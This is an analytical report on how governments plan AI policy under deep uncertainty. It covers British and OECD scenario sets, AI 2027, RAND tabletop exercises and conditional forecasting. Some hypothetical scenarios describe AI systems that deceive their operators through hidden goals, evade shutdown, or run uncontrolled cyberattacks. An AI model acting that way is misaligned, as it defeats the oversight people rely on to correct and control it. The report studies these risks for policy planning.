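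Gan's model is similarly sensitive to values. Lowering the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent does not change whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. But a different assumption about how quickly additional AI services lose value to customers can reverse the answer.

Analysts can test a policy against different losses, just as they can against different probabilities. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Lempert and colleagues want a robust policy to perform well under different value judgements as well as in different futures. Such tests can show which disagreements affect the choice, but they cannot settle them. How officials might set the size of the gains and losses is a separate problem.

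### Does the method lead to better decisions?

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust decision making is too new for anyone to have observed whether it produces better results over several decades, and that studies have instead examined how people use and perceive it. The improvement in the Californian water plan, from about 120 failures to 25, was simulated.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that advice built on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when uncertainty is deep. Even if that is right, it does not show that testing policies against simulated futures works better. AI policy may provide evidence on this sooner than water planning, because AI changes quickly. A government that published its simulated futures today could check within two or three years whether any of them resembled what had happened,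 and whether its policy had failed under the conditions its analysts identified.

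## How do governments plan with scenarios instead of predictions?

Governments have mostly used written scenarios because they lack a good computer model for robust decision making on AI. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and officials can use it to test a plan without believing that future will happen.

### How the British government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. It began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly affect the future of AI but are hard to predict. They were how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each factor, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

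Analysts checked each outcome against every other and removed the combinations they found implausible or incoherent, which left 13 of the 32. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Because they were not voting on likelihood, a future that many people expected could be left out if it resembled another on the list.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) deliberately left out any largely pleasant future. Most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios contained no action by the British government.

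The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June. The office now treats job displacement separately from adoption, which brings the number of uncertainties to six. It scores each from 1 to 5. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
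|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and access is cheap. A high score for security means AI stays under control and causes little serious harm. Even a capability score of 1 means AI is substantially better than it was in mid-2026.

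In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code and matches a competent assistant on clearly defined tasks, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. In Slow Burn, AI helps discover drugs and fix software flaws but adds very little to the economy. Fake videos and persuasive AI agents weaken trust in elections. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones. Businesses get cheap AI and become considerably more productive, but criminals and hostile states can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which gather resources and evade shutdown.

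Human-level AI arrives by 2030 in the next two scenarios, at least in the sense that AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. It can do most of the work of a remote employee. In Augmented Growth, it improves healthcare and raises wages, and economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, but many workers lose skills and struggle when the AI fails. In Transformation Economy, people get similar medical and scientific benefits, but two American companies dominate the market and employers mostly use AI to replace staff. Unemployment rises to recession levels, so consumers spend less, which cancels almost all the expected growth.

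Take-Off is the scenario with superintelligence. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and does decades of science in years. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. But the leading AI system developed hidden goals during training, and it deceives its operators while running critical systems. People dismiss the warnings because the United States and China are in an arms race.

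None of the scenarios describes a future in which superintelligence arrives and works as intended, because the only one with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1. A minister therefore cannot use them to ask how Britain would share the gains from safe superintelligence. If a policy fails in Take-Off, it may also be hard to tell whether the speed of progress or the loss of control caused the failure.

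### Why there are no probabilities and no British policies

The office decided that estimating each scenario's likelihood was outside the project's scope. It regards the future of AI as deeply uncertain, and holds that more data or probability calculations cannot resolve such uncertainty. The scenarios also overlap, because the real future could combine parts of several or move from one to another. The probabilities of the five scenarios would therefore not have to add up to 100%.

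More data can still change the odds. In the two slow scenarios, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is more than three working days, though only at a 50 percent success rate. Five months after publication, the best public models had roughly reached the level of the slow scenarios on this one ability.

The office left British policy out of the scenarios so that departments could add their own and see what changed. If Transformation Economy already included a national retraining scheme, a department testing a similar scheme would count its benefits twice. Other governments do act in the scenarios, for example by restricting chip exports. The unemployment in Transformation Economy is therefore what might happen if Britain did nothing. The office called such inaction implausible in its earlier report, so the unemployment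 should not be quoted as a forecast.

### Testing a retraining programme

The office recommends three kinds of exercise. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that could lead there. They can also test how a sudden shock would affect a plan. In a stress test, they check one policy against every scenario, note where it fails, and look for changes that would help in more than one future.

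Suppose Britain sets up a programme with 50,000 places a year for office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. It gives them a year of training for other office work, such as managing projects or checking what AI produces.

In Slow Burn, the programme mostly works. AI displaces few people, and those people can find other jobs, although often for much less pay. But some employers respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing anyone. Graduates who can't find a first job as a result would not qualify for the programme, because they haven't lost a job. The government could fix this by admitting people looking for their first office job.

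In Open Frontier, technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most find work again, so the programme would look successful if officials counted only how many people found jobs. Many of the new jobs pay far less, because few well-paid jobs open up except in integrating and auditing AI. Training 50,000 people a year for that work could produce more auditors than employers want. The government could move training places to health and education, where AI has little effect on employment, and temporarily top up the wages of people who take a pay cut.

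The Augmented Growth scenario suits the programme best. In it, companies create many jobs in AI and its oversight, and overall unemployment stays stable. The main problem is waste, since growing companies would have trained many of these people anyway. Asking employers to share the cost would reduce the waste.

In Transformation Economy, the programme is far too small. Suppose AI eliminates 600,000 office jobs in a year. Half of the people replaced find new work in this scenario, which leaves 300,000 without jobs. If all 50,000 trainees came from that group and 60 percent of them got jobs, the programme would help 30,000 people, or one in ten of those without work. Some of those 30,000 would take jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got.

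The programme also trains people for work that AI is taking over, while most new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. And because tax receipts fall as welfare spending rises, the Treasury would be looking for savings just when the programme needed to grow. To fix this, the government would have to move most training places to fields such as care and construction, and set money aside in advance.

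In the Take-Off scenario, the training programme would fail even with better courses, because most people can no longer contribute much through cognitive work and a year-long office course could be obsolete before it ended. The country is rich enough to support people without jobs, but most of the gains go to people who own assets, so income support funded by taxes on capital would help more than training. Neither policy would address the AI system that is deceiving its operators.

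The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, yet the programme succeeds in one and fails in the other. The outcome depends on whether employers use AI to assist their staff or to replace them. Even with a perfect forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, a minister would therefore not know whether to fund the programme. It would be more useful to track the share of displaced workers who find new jobs within six months.

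The government could start with a modest programme that admits first-time jobseekers and teaches some in-person work as well as office skills. It could also draft an income support scheme now, for use if retraining stops working.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four futures for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. They concentrate on what AI can do:

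- **Progress Stalls:** AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. It can do some tasks that take people hours, but it needs detailed instructions and frequent checking.
- **Progress Slows:** AI is a useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- **Progress Continues:** AI completes many professional tasks that take a month, with people setting the general direction.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own plans in pursuit of broad goals.

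The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. Every scenario has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly. In one, for example, AI does excellent digital work but cannot handle the physical world.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities either, but they list reasons for and against each scenario. They compare a stall in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots as planes approached the sound barrier. One reason they give against a stall is that researchers will probably find at least some better algorithms by 2030.

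The British set has no equivalent of Progress Stalls, because AI improves substantially even in Slow Burn. The OECD set would be little use for testing the retraining programme, because Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would both count as Progress Continues, and whether the programme works depends on which of them occurs.

The OECD evidence stops in October 2025, and one scenario is already partly out of date. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 has a 50 percent chance of completing a software task that takes a person four hours. METR now estimates that AI has the same chance on tasks nearly seven times as long. The scenario could still prove right about some other abilities, such as controlling robots, but a department that tested a software policy against it today would be preparing for a future that is no longer possible. Unless someone reviews the scenarios regularly, officials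 will keep considering futures that events have ruled out.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

A government that uses five short scenarios can cover a wide range of futures, but each scenario has little detail about who does what and why. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead wrote *AI 2027* as one long narrative. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

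The story branches when a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using an AI system to do research 50 times as fast but cannot tell whether the system shares the company's goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, so OpenBrain may lose the race if it stops, but it may lose control of the AI if it continues.

In the "race" ending, the company continues and humanity dies out. Kokotajlo and colleagues then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from roughly the same starting point. There, people keep control of the AI, but a very small group ends up with power that nobody can take back. Most of what comes before the decision that separates the endings is the same, so readers can easily examine that decision, though they do not learn how likely either ending is.

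*AI 2027* was a forecast, and events have so far moved only somewhat more slowly than it described. The group that wrote it has since written similar scenarios to test whether policies would work.

### Writing a future in which the policy succeeds

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone recommending a policy test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next. They should also check whether each government and company in the story is doing what best serves its own interests. For example, a plan depends on luck if its treaty survives only because nobody tries to cheat.

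The group includes retraining among its examples of policies that fail. If AI automates all office work and then masters robotics, it can also do the jobs people have retrained for. Under the British scenarios, however, retraining for physical work might still help people for a decade or so, because the office expects robots to lag behind AI that does office work and thinks large-scale automation of physical work could arrive by 2040.

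The group is also sceptical of laws that make AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, such a law might prevent some risky products, but it would not help OpenBrain decide whether to shut down its most advanced system. This is a fair criticism of liability as a complete plan. Liability could still do a lot of good in Open Frontier, where many companies release powerful models and the damage is serious but survivable. A policy can fail the test because the chosen story is about a different problem. The group concedes this and says the test works best for "grand plan" proposals.

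Writing a scenario changed the group's plan. In a draft, the United States and China agreed to pause development before AI could outperform the best programmers. The writers realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it, and gave this work higher priority in their current recommendations.

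A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The group compares the test to asking construction companies for blueprints, which helps to reject bad bids but doesn't justify hiring the first company that sends one.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of others catch up. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy chips that the other had added since the deal.

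Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Semafor reported that supporters of faster development had already criticised the plan and dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

Plan A is a recommendation that its writers do not expect governments to adopt. It also predicts what its proposed deal between two countries would cause, but nobody can check those predictions unless the two countries sign something similar.

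Plan A's dates already look late. Its 2029 deal could come after the systems it was supposed to delay if AI matches top experts before 2028, which the group behind Plan A considered a serious possibility in its November forecast. The group said in July that it chose a timeline because a story needs one, and that it wanted a deal soon. A government that used Plan A as a timetable would be making the mistake the group warned about.

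### Rehearsing a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, participants make the decisions instead of the scenario's writer, and they may do things the writer did not expect. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior officials advising the American president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

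In the first half, players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter any move against Taiwan. If an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks. The government could hardly do both at once, so players wanted experts who could quickly trace an AI attack to its source.

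Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Officials could start answering those questions now, without a forecast of when such an attack might occur.

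In another exercise, players had to respond to a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within a year, and then to an American company's claim that it already had AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Both groups needed a way to check the company's claim.

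These exercises are better at exposing gaps than at showing which policies work. RAND's researchers decided in advance that AI was behind the attack, so the results are not evidence of how likely that is. They also adjusted the scenario between runs and picked out the main themes from written notes. One of the four groups had only one current or former official and nine junior analysts, whose reactions may not resemble those of a real cabinet.

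RAND has at least repeated the exercises often enough to look for patterns. The team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, according to Rich Girven, who works on the programme. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues later ran ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, and reported on them in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026).

### A legal duty to plan for AGI

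A US law now requires defence officials to plan for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, directs the defence secretary to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services.

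The committee must analyse where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", including the possible routes to AGI, and assess what America's adversaries might do with it. It must also write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists today, and a strategy that covers budgets, measurable goals and how people can override AI systems. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The defence department must publish the unclassified part of the report.

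Congress did not require the committee to use scenarios or state probabilities and, as Lawfare notes, did not define AGI. The committee could therefore satisfy the law with a single forecast, or with a definition of AGI that makes it look distant. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027. If AI companies have superhuman AI researchers by then, as the AI Futures Project expects, the committee will expire just as its subject becomes urgent unless Congress renews it.

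### What can go wrong with scenarios

People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it, a bias psychologists call the simulation heuristic. But adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has only an 11 percent chance of happening. The AI Futures Project says that becoming too attached to one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its method, and it recommends policies that would also work in many other futures. Using several scenarios reduces the problem, though readers may still remember Take-Off better than Slow Burn because Take-Off is more frightening.

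When scenarios have no probabilities attached, officials can choose the one that suits them. A finance ministry could plan around the rising wages in Augmented Growth, while a security agency could use Take-Off to justify a very large budget. The Government Office for Science tells departments to test their plans against all five scenarios, but it does not enforce this.

Its own example shows how the choice of scenarios can matter. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to study how the health system would use advanced AI, so it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This left out Slow Burn, in which public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare. A hospital plan that relies on AI to save money is most likely to fail in that scenario.

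After a stress test, officials can reintroduce probabilities by calculating a threshold, as in the earlier example of takeoff. If preparing the income support scheme in advance cost £20 million and would save £1 billion in either Transformation Economy or Take-Off, it would be worthwhile if the chance of needing it were above 2 percent.

There is little evidence that scenarios have changed government decisions. The health department's case is the best documented. Its staff interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, analysed the transcripts, and used them to revise the scenarios. The published account describes this process in detail but does not name a policy that changed as a result. The Government Office for Science also says that departments have used its scenarios widely, but does not say which decisions they influenced.

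Other scenario work has mostly led to more analysis. According to the OECD, its four scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses observations from five RAND exercises to study how businesses and civil society could help manage AI risks. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a day of scenario exercises in 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare immediately for the hardest cases but calls its findings preliminary.

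Governments often keep their policy discussions secret, so scenario exercises may have changed some decisions without outsiders knowing. A department could produce better evidence with almost no extra work by writing down its plan and budget before an exercise and publishing what it changed afterwards.

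## Can a forecast show what a policy would change?

The probability of an event does not show whether a policy would change that probability. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why officials have made so little use of forecasts. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how timelines would change under a different level of investment or a new diplomatic agreement.

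A conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome assuming that some event or policy occurs. Forecasters usually make these in pairs, such as the chance of a catastrophe if Congress passes a law and the chance if it does not. They can do the same with a capability, for example by estimating the chance of an epidemic if AI can teach a novice to make a virus and the chance if it cannot. The gap between the two estimates often does not equal the effect of the law or the capability, and a law that reduces a risk can even appear to increase it.

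### A workshop on AI policy in 2023

In the spring of 2023, Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy took part. They started from four scenarios for 2030 and listed the developments that could lead to each. Then they forecast whether governments would adopt certain policies, and what would happen if those policies were adopted. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median forecasts.

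| Policy | Probability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on compute for training AI, by 2027 | 15% | Not adopted |
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| API restrictions, by 2027 | 7% | Not adopted |
| API restrictions and a ban on openly releasing the most powerful models, by 2027 | 5% | Not adopted |
| Compulsory chip firmware that tracks use, by 2028 | 7% | Deadline still ahead |
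| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs, by 2030 | 16% | Deadline still ahead |

The surprise was the reporting rule, which President Biden introduced by executive order five months after Aldred's report. It made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The six probabilities add up to 0.65, so one such surprise is not a sign of poor forecasting. But the participants had expected an accident to make new rules more likely. They gave compute limits by 2025 a 30 percent chance if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, compared with 10 percent otherwise. No disaster prompted Biden's order, and it ended because a new president took office.

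Participants were most hopeful about API restrictions. An API is the channel through which other software uses a model. The restrictions would stop a model from calling itself to improve the software that lets it act as an agent. They gave this kind of runaway self-improvement a 90 percent chance without the restrictions and a 67 percent chance with them. If the restrictions caused the whole difference, raising their chance of adoption from 7 to 17 percent would lower the overall probability of runaway self-improvement by 2.3 percentage points.

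Conditional questions can also reveal a policy's side effects. Participants gave a 51 percent chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030, but 68 percent if the government limited compute, because the leaders could not get as far ahead. More developers could intensify the race, although the group that studied this thought slower progress would matter more.

Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Aldred warns against treating the numbers as authoritative.

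### AI and the risk of an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, covered a narrower subject with more people. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how that estimate would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

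| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their best models closed and protect them against "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its makers forbid. Governments would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimate that the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk from AI.

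One of the assumptions had already come true. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030.

If the experts' conditional forecasts described how they would change their minds, their estimate for 2028 should then have risen from 0.3 percent to about 1.5 percent. A later survey suggests it may not have. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3's result, and the median was still 0.3 percent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later group had a larger share of superforecasters and its question also counted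 outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, people may be poor at predicting how much a piece of news would change their forecasts.

### When a good law looks harmful

Suppose the world is either dangerous or benign, and a law would halve the risk of catastrophe in both cases. Legislators have some idea of which world they are in, so they are much more likely to pass the law if the world is dangerous.

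| | Dangerous world | Benign world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Risk without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with the law | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |

Of 100 imagined futures, 20 are dangerous, and the law passes in 16 of them. The other 80 are benign, and the law passes in eight. The law therefore passes in 24 futures, two-thirds of which are dangerous, and the average risk across all 24 is 7 percent. Of the 76 futures without the law, only four are dangerous, and the average risk across all 76 is about 3 percent.

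An accurate forecaster would therefore report a risk of 7 percent if the law passes and 3 percent if it does not. A minister who mistook this difference for the law's effect would reject the law. But passing the law in all 100 futures would give an average risk of 2.8 percent, compared with 5.6 percent if it never passed.

Both conditional forecasts are correct, but they don't answer the minister's question. They describe what we should expect if we learn that the law has passed, and its passing is evidence that the world is dangerous. Statisticians call this confounding. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on letting prediction markets choose policies, gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking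 the vitamin helps only a little, if at all.

A forecast of what will happen if a policy is adopted may not show what the policy would cause. In 2022 an online market put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the prices implied 5.4 percent if it did not. The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, thinks traders probably did fear that a no-fly zone would lead to escalation. But the same prices would also make sense if the zone were harmless and declaring it merely revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive.

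A policy and an outcome can also be correlated because the outcome leads to the policy. The workshop's participants believed that an AI disaster would make compute limits more likely. If they later learned only that a government had imposed limits, they should therefore think it more likely that a disaster had already happened, however well the limits worked.

Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is. Workshop participants gave API restrictions a 7 percent chance, and gave a 5 percent chance to both the restrictions and the ban on open release, so the ban would accompany the restrictions about five times in seven. They put the chance of self-improvement at 60 percent with both policies and 67 percent with API restrictions, whether or not the ban came too. For these figures to be consistent, the chance with API restrictions alone must be about 85 percent, only five points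 below the 90 percent without them. Most of the apparent benefit of the restrictions would then depend on the ban. Medians from such small groups need not be exactly consistent, but an official who read only the 67 percent figure could have backed the restrictions, the less effective of the two policies.

The 1.5 percent in the epidemic study may overstate what one skill adds. An expert who expected AI to match virologists in the 2030s, but must then assume that it does so by early 2026, may conclude that AI is advancing faster in every respect.

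### Questions that get closer to cause and effect

One remedy is to ask forecasters to assume the evidence legislators will have before they vote. In the invented example, a forecaster who knows the world is dangerous will say 20 percent without the law and 10 percent with it, which is the right comparison. The safeguards question in the epidemic study works similarly, because the experts first assumed what AI could do and then added the safeguards. Counting only outcomes that come after the vote also helps, because those disasters cannot have caused the law.

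This fails if legislators know more than the forecasters. Suppose a public safety test identifies the kind of world correctly nine times in ten, but legislators also have private briefings and still pass the law with the probabilities in the table. After an alarming test result, the forecast risk is 9.5 percent with the law and 8 percent without it, so the law still looks harmful, even though imposing it then would cut the risk from 14.5 to 7.2 percent.

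If chance decides who gets a policy, its adoption gives no information about the world. dynomight suggests that a decision-maker could promise to roll a 20-sided die. If it landed on one chosen face, a coin toss would decide the policy, and otherwise all bets would be cancelled. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed counting only bets on very close votes, where the result is nearly random. A labour ministry could allocate retraining places by lottery, but no government will decide on a treaty with China at random.

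Forecasters can still be wrong about a randomised trial. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI models. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. In fact, 6.6 percent of the internet-only group and 5.2 percent of the AI group did, or about five people and four people. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it tested the models of mid-2025. But it gave forecasters causal evidence to learn from, and their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

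AI may be able to predict a policy's effects cheaply. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models read the plans for economic experiments and predicted the size of the effects. Their predictions were much more accurate than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. A ministry could use such forecasts to choose which retraining schemes to try first. The forecasts are less useful for a national AI law because there are few comparable experiments to learn from.

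Forecasters can instead imagine that someone imposes a policy, ignoring the political or other conditions that might lead to it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to judge six American policies this way. The median economist expected generous retraining grants to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, and 0.5 points to the share of adults who have or want a job. The median economist expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15 percent sales tax, to leave growth unchanged and reduce that share by 2 points. A tax on the electricity that AI uses was expected to change neither.

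The instruction matters because many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make a basic income more likely. Without the instruction, a forecast "given a basic income" would have included the job losses that led to the policy. But forecasters should not hold everything fixed. A large federal AI programme might raise growth partly by speeding up AI, and a question that assumes rapid progress leaves out that benefit. This may be one reason economists expected the programme to add 0.3 points to growth in general but only 0.2 points if AI progress was rapid.

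Nobody can score an estimate of the grants' effect that comes from imagining their adoption, because nobody will see the same years both with and without them. The economists' combined forecasts for annual growth ranged from about 0.7 to 4.6 percent, so an effect of 0.1 percentage points would be too small to detect in the national accounts.

Researchers who simulate AI policies with language models have not solved this problem. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), Le, Bui and colleagues collected 1,260 policies and trained a small model to predict which groups each would help or harm. It did better than much larger models not trained for the task, but the answers counted as correct came from researchers' judgements and automatic labels, and two human annotators agreed on only 72 percent of a sample. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*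 (2026), a language model wrote stories about harm from AI and rewrote them as if a policy were in force. A second model then scored how severe the harm would seem to ordinary people. This could help officials notice harms they had overlooked, but the scores only measure a policy's effect within the stories.

Officials can also ask forecasters to explain how a policy would work and estimate each step. Suppose 80 percent of would-be attackers would need to buy synthetic DNA, a screening law would cover 90 percent of suppliers, and screening would catch 70 percent of dangerous orders. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that the law would stop about half of the attacks. Officials can check the 70 percent figure within months by sending suppliers disguised test orders. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that attackers choose suppliers at random. If they all learn which 10 percent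 do not screen, the law will stop none of them.

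## How can the benefits and harms of human-level AI be weighed against each other?

Policymakers could find it hard to weigh a policy's benefits against its harms even if they knew exactly what it would do. Faster AI progress might raise both incomes and the chance of a catastrophe, which are measured in different units. Economists compare them by asking how much income people would give up to avoid a risk of death. Their estimates of the acceptable risk of extinction range from one in three to almost zero. Most of that range comes from assumptions about what people value, not from forecasts about AI.

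### The main gains and harms

| Effect | Estimate or finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 2.5% otherwise expected | Median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues |
| Health | 1.1 million lives saved by 2070 if self-driving cars go on sale early, 580,000 if they go on sale late | One example from RAND's simulations |
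| Science | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026; researchers had expected such a result around 2054 | Computer-checked proof, and a survey from 2024 |
| Public services | Better healthcare, but staff who struggle when the AI fails | One of the British government's five scenarios, with no probability |
| Loss of control | About a 3% chance that AI wipes out all or nearly all people by 2100 | Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 |
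| Misuse | Chance of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | Median of 46 experts |
| Displaced labour | Share of American adults in the labour force falls from 62.6% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Median economist in the same survey |
| Concentrated power | Richest tenth's share of American wealth rises from 71% to 80% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Median economist in the same survey |

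The evidence for the gains is weaker than it looks. The health figures are about self-driving cars, and the public services row comes from a scenario, not a forecast. Wealth is also only a rough measure of power, because a small group could control the best AI systems without owning much more than it does now.

The estimates for loss of control vary the most. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters see a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction from all causes by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 percentage points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

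Growth estimates also differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes this largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists do not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups also disagree when they assume the same AI progress. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists who assumed this scenario expected growth of only 3.5 percent, while AI experts who assumed it expected 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Growth of 3.5 percent would make the American economy a quarter larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would.

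The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. The survey ended in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), so they might give it a higher chance today. The survey's other forecasts for that scenario include 6 percent unemployment in both 2030 and 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Most of the people who leave work would therefore stop looking for it and would not be counted as unemployed.

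### Break-even risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting for the benefits AI could bring. Most later work on the question builds on this paper.

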